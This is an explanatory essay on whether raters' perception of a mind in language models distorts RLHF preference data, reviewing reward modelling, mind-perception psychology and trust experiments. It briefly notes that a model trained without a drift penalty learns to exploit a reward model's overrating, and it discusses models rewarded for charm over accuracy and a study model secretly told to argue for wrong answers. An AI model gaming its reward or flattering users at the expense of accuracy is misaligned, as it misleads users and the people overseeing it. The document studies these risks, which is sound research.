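# Does anthropomorphism distort the human ratings used to train language models?

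## How ratings train a model, and where a perceived mind could enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training, after which it imitates that writing, including its falsehoods and rudeness. RLHF is one way to correct this. People compare the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the sort of answer they chose.

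Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human properties to things that are not human. People do it to cars and storms, and they do it readily to programs that talk. Some of the people who rate a model's answers may therefore get the impression that the answers come from someone who knows things or cares. If that impression affects their ratings, training will make the model sound more like a person, whether or not it is right more often. This worry is plausible, but when stated loosely it combines several claims that need quite different evidence.

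### From a choice to a reward

The process starts with a prompt, such as a user's question about how to get limescale out of a kettle. The developers have the model answer twice, and a rater (a person paid or invited to judge model answers) picks the better answer. Records of such choices make up the preference data. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how developers use these data. Where several raters have judged the same answers, the developers combine the verdicts, for example by majority vote. They then fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer, including answers no rater has seen. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

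Getting from choices to scores takes a formula, because a choice is not a number. The usual one carries the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73 per cent and a lead of two points about 88 per cent, and no lead, however large, gives certainty. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each record pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, and it pushes harder the less the reward model expected the result. An upset that had a 12 per cent chance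 moves the scores about seven times as far as a result that had an 88 per cent chance.

The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so anything that raises both scores by the same amount has no effect. It also leaves out raters' reasons, so a rater who chose A because it was correct leaves the same record as one who chose it because it was charming.

In the last step, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Some developers skip the reward model. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Coyne points out that nearly everything one can say about raters in RLHF applies to this method too.

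Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others besides RLHF. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for instance against a known solution, and reward the model for passing. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have another language model score each answer against them. A language model can also do the comparing in place of people, which is called AI feedback. Coyne describes it as much cheaper than human rating and, in early studies, about as good or better on benchmarks. People are still involved, however. For example, Anthropic engages workers for "preference selection" as well as safety testing, according to its system card for the model Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that keeps a record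 of technology companies' documents. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

Automatic checking has taken over tasks where a model's charm could never have helped much, since a program either passes its tests or does not. Human raters now largely judge conversation, advice and explanation, where tone can influence ratings most. Replacing raters with a model judge does not clearly remove their tastes if the judge was itself trained with RLHF. *JudgmentBench* also lists recent methods that use preference data to train the systems that write rubrics, so a bias in the comparisons could reach the rubrics.

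### How people come to see a mind

Psychologists were studying how people ascribe minds to things well before anyone trained a chatbot this way. The standard reference, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), analysed 2,399 completed web surveys. Each survey showed pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including an infant, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet, and asked which was more capable of one thing, such as feeling pain or making plans. The rater's task is similar to these paired comparisons. The surveys covered eighteen mental capacities, and a factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many correlated measurements, found two. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and joy, while Agency included self-control, morality, memory, planning and thought. Respondents rated God high on Agency and low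 on Experience.

The two dimensions correlated with different moral attitudes. Respondents' views on which character more deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with Agency but only 0.22 with Experience. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with Experience and 0.26 with Agency. So it matters which kind of mind a person sees. Below, "attributed intelligence" means perceived knowing, reasoning, remembering and planning, and "attributed experience" means perceived feeling. A rater who credits a model with intelligence has a reason, good or bad, to believe what it says about a drug, while one who credits it with feeling has a reason to value its condolences and may be reluctant to give it a low rating.

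The two-factor result warrants caution. Experience alone explained 88 per cent of the variance and Agency a further 8, and some capacities belong almost equally to both factors. In Gray and colleagues' table of loadings, these include consciousness (0.71 and 0.69) and thought. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature. Their four studies yielded three clusters, which they labelled body, heart and mind, each mixing aspects of experience with aspects of agency. Kismet is also a poor stand-in for a system that writes fluent prose, because it communicated by gaze, facial expression and vocal babble. Still, a division between thinking and feeling recurs in work on language models. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) finds one strand of the literature on attributions of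 understanding and knowledge, and another on attributions of empathy and care.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to anthropomorphise when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to deal effectively with the thing in front of them, and when they lack social connection. The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* explains this as ordinary inference, in which people who cannot see inside something reason from their own minds, which they know best, and from what other people are like. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, 2010) says that uncertainty increases the wish to predict and control, which makes a mind a more attractive explanation.

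The theory points in different directions for raters. Fluent first-person prose surely brings knowledge of humans to mind. But a rater working through a queue of comparisons is not trying to get along with the model, and has less need to predict it than a user who depends on it. Some raters will also be lonelier than others. Raters should therefore differ a good deal in how much mind they see in the model, and a study can use those differences.

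### Social habits without belief

A separate line of research complicates the picture. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) describes an experiment in which twenty-two people individually used a computer that taught them twenty facts, tested them, and then told them it had done a great job. Half of them evaluated the computer on the same machine, while the other half answered the same questions on a second machine across the room. Those who used the same machine gave more favourable ratings on twenty of twenty-two adjectives (the list included "accurate", "competent" and "friendly"), and their answers varied less. They were polite to the computer, much as they would be to a person who asked, "How did I do?"

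The participants used computers daily, many were programmers, and all denied that they would ever change an evaluation to be polite to a machine. Their ratings contradicted this, and Reeves and Nass concluded that the participants had been polite without realizing it. Reeves and Nass define anthropomorphism as the mistaken belief that an object is human, and say that it is rare and was not the basis of what they observed. In their view, people respond socially to computers automatically, even though they know that computers are not human. Nass and Moon drew on a wider set of experiments, covering politeness, reciprocity and computer "personality", and also concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the results.

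This finding shows that social habits can influence an evaluation even when people know what they are evaluating. It also shows that this can happen without any belief in a mind, at least on Reeves and Nass's demanding definition. Mind attribution in a looser sense, which includes passing impressions as well as settled beliefs, is harder to rule out, since people may be as unaware of such impressions as these participants were of their politeness. The claim that people treat programs and people alike is also disputed. Schechtman et al. found important differences between how people behave in conversation with a program and how they behave with what they believe to be a person, so belief about the partner seems to have some effect.

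The politeness result also may not apply directly to RLHF, because the rating tasks differ. The twenty-two participants rated one computer on fixed scales, whereas an RLHF rater usually chooses between two answers from the same model or from models with the same standing. A general kindness towards the machine would raise both answers equally, so it would cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula.

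### Cue, framing and attribution

Writers on this subject use "anthropomorphism" to mean at least three things. One is the presence of anthropomorphic cues in an answer, meaning any features of the text that suggest a person behind it. Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, sorted the cues in earlier work into five groups, by whether they suggest feelings or opinions, social skills, cognitive abilities, a sense of self, or physical action in the world. They also gave 700 real exchanges with language models to 350 people, who marked whatever struck them as human-like and rewrote it. In about four out of five answers, at least one participant found something human-like.

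Participants marked warmth and "I think", but also length, which some read as a sign of having considered many sides of a matter, and expressions of uncertainty, from "maybe" to a stated confidence of 100 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also note that a single phrase such as "I'm sorry" can convey an emotion, sympathy for the user and a self that is sorry. It is therefore hard for an experimenter to change how human an answer seems without changing anything else about it. Hedging and length, for example, also affect how people judge accuracy, for reasons that may have nothing to do with perceiving a mind.

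Anthropomorphic framing is information outside the answer that presents the model to the rater as person-like, such as a description of it as a companion, or a human name and portrait at the top of the screen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that representing a model as a speaker, assistant or companion is enough for people to bring a whole set of social expectations to it. Framing appeals to experimenters because they can change it while keeping the text exactly the same. Sundar and Nass (2000) used an early version of this design in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. Everyone in their first study had an identical interaction, but some were told that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers.

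Finally, mind attribution is the rater's belief or impression that the model has mental capacities, not a property of the text or the screen. Two raters may read the same sentence under the same heading and form completely different impressions. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) argue that research on robots has long used one word both for how human a machine looks and for what people read into it, which makes it difficult to know which of the two produces the reported effects. They suspect that human-like design affects people's responses through attribution.

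Cues do not translate into attribution in any fixed proportion. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) reports that non-verbal cues such as emoticons and typing indicators made a conversational agent seem less human on their own, and more human when they came together with a name or a chatty style. The same work describes an experiment by Araujo, published in 2018, that varied cues and framing separately. One version of an agent had the name Jamie and informal language, the other a machine-style name and formal language, and Araujo crossed this difference with how the study presented the agent. The human-like version did raise attribution. (The name shows how thin the line can be: Jamie as a signature at the foot of an answer is a cue, and Jamie in the instructions to the rater is framing.)

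### The hypothesis as a chain

With these terms the worry becomes a sequence of causes:

1. An anthropomorphic cue in an answer, or an anthropomorphic framing of the model, reaches the rater.
2. The rater attributes a mind to the model, or more of one than before.
3. Because of that attribution, the rater favours an answer that the rater would otherwise have passed over.
4. Enough raters do this in the same direction for the reward model to score such answers too highly.
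5. Training on those scores changes how the language model answers.

If any step fails, the effect does not occur. Raters might notice the cue without perceiving a mind, or they might perceive a mind and still judge the answers on their merits. Their choices might be biased, but the bias could be too small or too evenly spread for the reward model to learn. Developers might also correct the scores before training on them.

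Cue and framing enter the chain differently, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows how. Suppose, as a rough sketch, that a rater's score for an answer is its accuracy, plus a weight w times its warmth, plus a constant c for general goodwill towards the model. When the rater compares A with B, c cancels, and the difference comes to

(accuracy of A − accuracy of B) + w × (warmth of A − warmth of B)

A cue that appears in only one answer changes the second term directly. Framing applies to both answers, so if it only makes the rater fonder of the model, it raises c and doesn't change the preference data. It can do harm only if it raises w, so that a rater who thinks of the model as a person cares more about warmth, or if it changes how the rater judges accuracy. We therefore learn little about how framing would affect a reward model from an experiment in which framing raises people's ratings of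 a model across the board.

The middle links are the hardest to study. If people read two versions of an answer, one plain and one with a friendly opening and a few uses of "I", and prefer the friendly one, this shows that the cue affected their choice, but not that they attributed a mind to the model. They may simply enjoy friendly prose, or respond out of social habit, as Reeves and Nass suggest. They may also treat the cue as information. In ordinary life, "I am certain" is some evidence that the speaker is right, and a reader can weigh it without any view about the speaker's inner life.

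Asking people afterwards how much mind they saw in the model is of limited help, because liking an answer may lead them to attribute more mind to the model. Attribution would then rise with preference without having caused it. Better evidence would come from changing the attribution while keeping the answer fixed, as framing experiments try to do, or from measuring attribution before the choice and testing whether the cue mainly affects people who see a mind. None of these designs is perfect, since describing the model differently may also change how accurate people expect it to be.

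Which path the effect takes may matter little to a developer who only wants to remove a bias. If friendly openings win comparisons they should lose, the developer can strip them out or correct for them without knowing why they win. Other remedies depend on the cause. Reminding raters that the model has no feelings can only help if some belief about feelings affected their ratings, and the evidence in *The Media Equation* suggests it may not have.

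### When a preference is a distortion

Even if the whole chain held, the ratings might not be distorted. Many people may simply prefer a friendly answer, and a training method based on people's preferences would be working as intended if it produced one. A preference for personable answers counts as a distortion here only when it creates a systematic gap between what the ratings reward and what the rating task was meant to measure. Tired raters' mistakes don't count, because they fall in both directions and mostly add noise to the scores. The harder part of the definition is deciding what the task was meant to measure, which depends on what raters are for.

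Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the developers' judgment, deciding new cases as the developers would if they had the time, in which case the developers are free to overrule them. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what some community believes and prefers. Or they may have the authority to decide as a representative group, a sort of "mini-legislature", whose decision gives the developers a reason to act whether or not there was a correct answer.

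Consider a user who writes that her mother died last week and that she cannot sleep. One answer gives sound advice about sleep. The other gives the same advice but begins with "I'm so sorry", and raters prefer it. If the raters' role is to extend the developers' judgement, this preference is a distortion if the developers had chosen a neutral manner, but not if they wanted warmth. This holds even if all grieving users would prefer the warm answer. Coyne assigns questions of tone mainly to this role, arguing that no fact settles them and that the developers own the product.

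If the raters supply evidence about what grieving people want, their preference misleads only to the extent that raters differ from mourners. They may differ, because a rater comparing two texts at a desk may admire a tender phrase that would seem empty to someone in the user's position. If the raters instead have authority, their choice settles the matter. One could still object that they chose under a false impression, for example because the framing led them to believe that the model really was sorry. That seems to me the most interesting version of the worry about comfort. The objection is to how the raters decided, since there is no right answer here for them to have missed.

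Now take a user who asks how much of a medicine to give a feverish child. One answer states the correct dose flatly. The other is warm and funny and gets the dose wrong, and raters choose it. Medication dosage is Coyne's own example of a task where raters supply evidence about facts, and on that reading the distortion is plain: the ratings were to track the right dose, and they tracked charm. It is nearly as plain if the raters extend the developers' judgement, provided that the developers would have rejected the wrong dose had they looked. (Developers who cared only about how long users stay in the conversation would have got what they asked for. The fault would then lie in the aim, and the ratings would have measured it faithfully.)

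Authority fits this example poorly, because no vote can make a dose safe. Coyne reserves this role largely for questions that no independent standard settles and on which reasonable people continue to disagree. A representative group might properly decide whether a model should give doses at all, or how gently it should speak to a frightened parent.

In practice, a rater usually gives one verdict on the whole answer. Coyne complains that instructions asking only for helpful, truthful and harmless answers don't specify whose standard the rater should apply. Coyne would have developers collect separate judgements of tone, accuracy and other qualities, with different raters and instructions where needed, but concedes that somebody must still decide how much each should count. Separate judgements would also make distortion easier to detect. They would show whether a rater chose the warm answer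 despite marking it less accurate, which developers may or may not want, or wrongly marked it as more accurate. A record of only which answer won doesn't show which of these happened.

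## Studies of whether people who see a mind in a model trust it more

Many people attribute minds to language models when researchers ask. In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT, and two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, where Colombatto teaches. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 participants from ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday matters such as food. Afterwards 90 per cent rated it as at least somewhat intelligent, 78 per cent as empathetic and 75 per cent as conscious.

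These figures depend a good deal on the question. The two-thirds in the American survey include everyone who chose anything above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked their participants an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and nearly a quarter mentioned its speed, but fewer than one in two hundred mentioned consciousness. People may tick "conscious" on a questionnaire that offers the word without having thought of it during the conversation. Raters don't see such a questionnaire while they work, so the survey figures probably overstate how often it occurs to them that a machine might be conscious.

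### Trust in a car called Iris

Older research gave good reason to expect that people who see a mind in a model would trust it more. *Talking body*, a paper on the voices and bodies of social agents, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 78 robot studies, which found that human-like features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. A larger meta-analysis that included chatbots and other service agents also found a positive effect.

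In the best-known experiment, *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and others had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice. During the simulation, another vehicle hit them in an accident that was almost impossible to avoid. The researchers measured the change in each driver's heart rate and had observers rate how startled the driver looked, reasoning that people who trust a car stay calmer. Drivers with Iris were calmer than drivers of the plain self-driving car by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They also rated the car higher on a measure of mind, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of the link between the type of car and overall trust.

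That measure had four questions, which asked how smart the car was and how well it could feel its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Nearly all of this concerns how intelligent people thought the car was, and even "feel" refers to sensing traffic. The experiment therefore supports the view that people trust a machine more when it seems to think, but it doesn't test whether they would trust a car that seemed to feel joy and fear.

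### Advice that came from ChatGPT, or seemed to

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, measured the two kinds of attribution separately. They recruited US adults online in July and August 2024, matched the sample to the census by age and gender, and kept 410 people after exclusions. They registered their main analyses in advance. They originally planned for 200 participants, but the first results were inconclusive, so they registered an extension before recruiting more.

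Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, the screen showed a choice attributed to ChatGPT and let the participant switch. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was correct 62 per cent of the time, nearly the same as the participants' own first answers (63 per cent). The advice contradicted participants on 39 per cent of the questions, and they switched on 58 per cent of those. Switching left their overall accuracy almost unchanged.

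Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on twenty other mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as memory and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear and happiness. About half of the participants did the ratings before the quiz, and the rest did them after it. They gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Forty-three per cent gave it the lowest possible score for consciousness.

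People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often when it contradicted them. Each additional point of rated intelligence went with an increase of about 0.31 percentage points (B = 0.31), so a gap of 25 points, roughly one standard deviation in this sample, would correspond to about 8 percentage points.

Attributed experience had a coefficient of −1.04, meaning that among people who thought ChatGPT equally intelligent, those who saw more feeling in it took its advice less. This coefficient is much larger than the one for intelligence, but the two are not directly comparable because the regression also allowed each attribution to change the effect of the other. Unless the researchers centred the ratings first, −1.04 is the slope for someone who sees no intelligence in ChatGPT. For someone with an average intelligence rating, the slope would be nearer −0.45, based on the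 published, rounded figures. The estimate of −1.04 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.04 to −0.04, which only just excludes zero. A further analysis of individual decisions gave coefficients of 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience, with much less uncertainty. The researchers had not planned that analysis, but it makes the negative result for experience more believable.

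The simple correlation between seeing consciousness in the model and taking its advice was tiny, at −0.10 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Colombatto and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The Bayes factor for a positive correlation against no correlation was 0.02, so the data were about fifty times as probable if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. It remained unclear whether there was a slight negative correlation or none.

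### What people report and what they do

At the end of the study, participants stated how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the quiz and in general. Those who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more general trust. The statistical evidence for this link was overwhelming, and the correlation was 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in general trust. But these participants took no more of ChatGPT's advice during the quiz than the others did, and perhaps a little less.

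Stated trust predicted behaviour quite well. Actual advice-taking correlated at 0.58 with trust in the quiz advice and at 0.41 with general trust. But whatever extra trust went with seeing consciousness in the model did not carry over into decisions. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may express trust and still act cautiously. A simpler explanation is that "trust in general" is a vague phrase that can cover goodwill and liking. People who see a mind in the model would readily grant it these, but they have little to do with a factual question such as the population of Colombia. This explanation fits the weaker link between seeing consciousness and stated trust in the quiz advice, where the correlation was only 0.11 and the Bayesian support was inconclusive.

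The effect can also be clearer in behaviour than in self-reports. In the driving simulator, drivers with Iris stayed calmer in the crash than drivers of the plain self-driving car, but they did not report significantly more trust. Being startled is an involuntary reaction rather than a decision, though, and a friendly human voice might relax a driver without changing any belief about the car.

It is unclear which of these measures a rater's verdict resembles. Like the quiz participants, a rater judges particular answers, but the rater will never act on them. If verdicts work more like stated trust, advice-taking experiments will underestimate how much a perceived mind sways raters.

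### Seeing a knower and seeing a feeler

The advice-taking results complicate the hypothesis that raters who see more mind in a model trust it more and so rate it higher. If people defer to a machine that seems to know things but hold back from one that seems to feel things, a single anthropomorphic cue could both raise and lower a rating. For example, "I remember how much this worried me" implies that the model has both a memory and an emotion. On a factual question, the two effects could cancel out. A researcher who measured only how human the answer seemed would then find no effect, even though raters had reacted to both the memory and the emotion.

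This finding gives some support to the worry about confident answers, because sounding sure is one way to seem knowledgeable. It somewhat weakens the worry about emotional fluency, at least for factual questions. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard an emotional machine as volatile or biased, but that the capacity for emotion may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

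Even the result for intelligence is weaker support than it looks, because the ten intelligence items included knowing and memory. People who think ChatGPT knows a lot will naturally take its advice on populations, and they could think the same of a search engine without seeing a mind in it. The belief was also reasonable, since the real ChatGPT would surely have scored above 62 per cent on this quiz. Participants deferred too much only because the researchers had replaced its answers with other people's guesses without telling them.

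Each participant gave one set of ratings to ChatGPT as a whole, and the study compared those who thought more highly of it with those who thought less highly of it. When a rater compares two answers from the same model, a high opinion of the whole model, like general goodwill, applies equally to both and cancels out. The study did not test whether one answer can make the model seem more capable of knowing or feeling than another answer does. Such a difference could bias the comparison.

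Colombatto and colleagues did not assign people to see more or less mind in ChatGPT, so some other trait could explain the correlations. For example, people who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so the apparent effect of attributing consciousness may partly reflect who uses such apps. The advice itself is less likely to have produced the attributions, because ratings of intelligence and experience were about the same whichever task came first and were unrelated to the accuracy of the advice a participant received. Only an experiment that changes how much mind people attribute to a model can settle the direction of cause. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an attempt to do this with videos that present the models as companions.

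### Changing the model's manner

Other researchers have varied how the model behaves. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students in Los Angeles, each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in every combination. For the other 57, the instructions varied its cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

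| Trait raised from minimal to maximal | Change in rated human-likeness | Change in rated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no significant change | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth mainly made the chatbot seem more human, while competence mainly made people trust it more. Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a curt, inept or obtuse chatbot did much worse, but an effusive one did little better than a pleasant one. The advice-taking study found a similar pattern. Affective empathy, the trait closest to attributed experience, neither raised nor lowered trust.

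Warmth raised trust somewhat, but the instructions defined warmth partly as trustworthiness and sincerity, so the chatbot may have presented itself as reliable as well as friendly. Participants also rated the warmer versions as slightly more competent, by about 0.4 of a point out of seven. That could be a halo effect, where liking one quality improves the impression of another. The same effect could make a friendly answer seem more accurate.

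The competence result is also ambiguous. Kadambi and colleagues' instructions mentioned confidence as well as intelligence and skill, so the highly competent chatbot may have given better answers, more confident ones, or both. If its answers were better, people were right to trust it more.

Each participant discussed one topic throughout. The chatbot seemed more human to those who discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle (4.09 out of seven in the warmth and competence group) than to those who discussed biology or American history (3.32), and the empathy group showed a similar difference. Trust did not differ significantly between personal and factual topics in either group. Kadambi and colleagues describe personal topics as amplifying the effects of the traits, but their topic analysis mostly shows higher ratings of human-likeness and closeness overall, which is a weaker finding. With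 only 25 to 32 people on each topic, and all trust self-reported, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in trust. The results suggest that a chatbot will seem more human to a rater judging a conversation about a break-up than to one judging a biology lesson, without the rater necessarily trusting it more.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran a much larger test in a second study, with 2,400 people in six countries. They gave some participants a chatbot with a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style. Others got one with a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, variable response times, and a warm, inquisitive manner. The human-like version raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 on a five-point scale, but had no significant effect on perceived intelligence, competence or consciousness. In a game with real incentives, participants decided how many of 100 points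 to entrust to the chatbot, and they gave the two versions nearly the same amount. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. Participants did send the human-like chatbot more messages.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model can seem more like a person without gaining trust. It probably gained no trust because it seemed no more capable. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found mixed results among experiments of this kind. In one, presenting the adviser as human affected advice-taking only once the analysis controlled for perceived competence. Still, entrusting points to a chatbot depends more on expecting it to be generous than on expecting it to be accurate, and participants had been chatting about topics like cooking, where accuracy mattered little. The averages may also hide differences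 between countries. Human-like design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, while one version of it lowered trust in Japan, though each version had only about 100 participants per country.

Raters can also prefer an answer for reasons other than trust. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study, 76 per cent of participants wanted future AI systems to be more human-like than the one they had just used. A rater with that preference could choose the more human-like answer without finding it more believable.

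### Whether raters resemble these participants

Raters see far more answers than these participants did, have instructions to follow, and judge answers as a job, which could make them either harder or easier to sway. The evidence on whether experience weakens the impression of a mind is inconsistent. In the 2023 survey, people who used ChatGPT more attributed more consciousness to it. The advice-taking study found no significant relationship with chatbot use, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no difference in anthropomorphism between heavy and light users of AI. None of these studies followed the same people over time, and ordinary use is not much like grading answers for hours.

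Raters might learn from experience to spot errors, but only if they find out which answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed reasoning questions with a model secretly instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, students learned to follow the consistently right model far more often (67 per cent of the time) than the consistently wrong one (21 per cent). Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent. The quiz participants in the advice-taking study, who also got no feedback on their answers, took slightly more advice in the second half than in the first.

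A rater who works through a queue without learning the right answers is in much the same position. Permission to look things up would help only with the answers the rater checks. Jones and colleagues' model also tried to persuade people in conversation, which put them under much more pressure than a rater feels when reading two finished texts.

*CompanionSim* (2026) comes closer to a rating task, because its participants scored simulated chatbots on likability, human-likeness and two kinds of trust. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence in the chatbot's competence, fell when the chatbot claimed to have desires, a body or a personal relationship with the user. If people trusted whatever seemed most like a person, these claims should have raised trust. Disclaimers about being an AI also reduced cognitive trust. Frequent users of AI gave higher scores on all four measures, but a general tendency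 to score higher would again cancel out when a rater compares responses.

The format of the judgement could matter more than the judge's experience. *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, a 2025 thesis by Jacobs, found that people preferred human-made art to AI-made art more strongly when they chose between works than when they scored them on a numerical scale. Most of the trust studies used scales, while RLHF commonly uses choices. A slight preference for a personable answer may barely change its score on a seven-point scale, yet determine which of two otherwise equally good answers a rater chooses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a lead of 0.2 points wins 55 per cent of such comparisons.

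## Experiments that change what people are told about the model or the author

The closest tests of anthropomorphic framing so far are two experiments with short videos, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*.

In November 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults with no AI expertise to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of less than five minutes, and the fourth watched nothing. All three videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how language models learn from text. The machine video explained how a model predicts the next word. The tool video listed uses for language models and gave tips on writing prompts. The companion video presented language models as social partners with their own intentions, and showed the model as a robot instead of the box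 used in the other two videos.

Participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, and the other groups 2.40. Ratings of cognitive capacities rose from 4.47 to 5.00 and emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, while physiological ones stayed at the bottom of the scale. The framing therefore raised attributed intelligence and attributed experience by about half a point each, although the emotional ratings measure experience only roughly because they also covered having intentions and holding beliefs. The effect survived when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so viewers were doing more than repeating what they had heard. Most of them still thought language models have little or no emotional life.

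The companion video led participants to see more mind in language models, but not to trust them more. Those who watched it rated their trust in the models' outputs at 4.31 out of seven, compared with 4.77 after the tool video. The other two groups fell between these figures, so the difference does not mean that the companion video reduced trust. The tool video had just shown people what the models are good for and how to get better results from them, which would tend to raise trust.

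### Agreement with the model's answers

In August 2025 the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, none of whom used language models more than twice a week. This time participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers and was obscure enough that few people would know which was correct. One asked whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach.

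Participants read a response of about 100 words from Theta and then gave their own answer. GPT-4o had generated all the responses in advance. Half of them were wrong. Independently of that, half contained a contradiction, such as 7 seconds in the first sentence and about 30 seconds further down.

The main measure was how often participants' answers agreed with Theta's, which was 75.8 per cent with no video, 75.1 after the machine video, 74.4 after the tool video and 76.6 after the companion video. These differences were well within what chance would produce (p = 0.487). The companion video again led participants to attribute greater mental capacities to language models, but it did not noticeably change how much they relied on Theta.

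This null result is evidence against a large effect, but the study could easily have missed a small one. Across all the videos, participants who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often, much as attributed intelligence predicted advice-taking in the population quiz. Attributing emotions to the models was not detectably related to agreement. Each additional point of attributed cognitive capacity was associated with an increase of 0.163 in the log-odds of agreement. If that link were causal, the half-point gain from the companion video would raise agreement from 75 per cent to about 76.5 per cent. The companion group agreed at almost exactly that rate, but with about 150 people in each group, the study could not distinguish such a small difference from chance.

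A framing matters for a reward model if it changes how much raters care about some difference between the answers, such as Theta's self-contradictions. Overall agreement doesn't quite measure this, since extra trust in every answer cancels out in a comparison. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85.2 per cent of the consistent responses and 62.3 per cent of the contradictory ones. The drop was steeper in the machine group, from 87.3 to 57.1 per cent (p = 0.012 for the interaction between video and consistency). The 62.3 per cent includes the machine group, so the other three groups must have averaged about 64. The machine group's overall agreement looked ordinary because it agreed slightly more with consistent responses and less with contradictory ones.

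The researchers suggest that presenting models as machines may help people stay vigilant. They had registered their test of the interaction in advance, which makes the result more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards. But it is a single result, and they did not find the difference in overall reliance that they had predicted. Interactions take far more data to estimate precisely than simple differences do, and those that reach significance in a modest sample tend to be overestimated. A second experiment with the same videos and new questions would be more useful than further analysis of this one.

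Even if the interaction is real, it is weak evidence about mind attribution. In the 2024 experiment, neither the machine video nor the tool video lowered attributed capacities compared with watching no video. If the machine video made viewers more careful, that was probably because it taught them that a model picks likely words, which is a reason to expect fluent nonsense. Wariness of contradictions also did not help participants get the answers right. They were correct about 45 per cent of the time whether or not Theta contradicted itself, because half of its contradictory responses reached the right conclusion. A rater would still be right to mark such a response down, since a reader cannot learn much from it.

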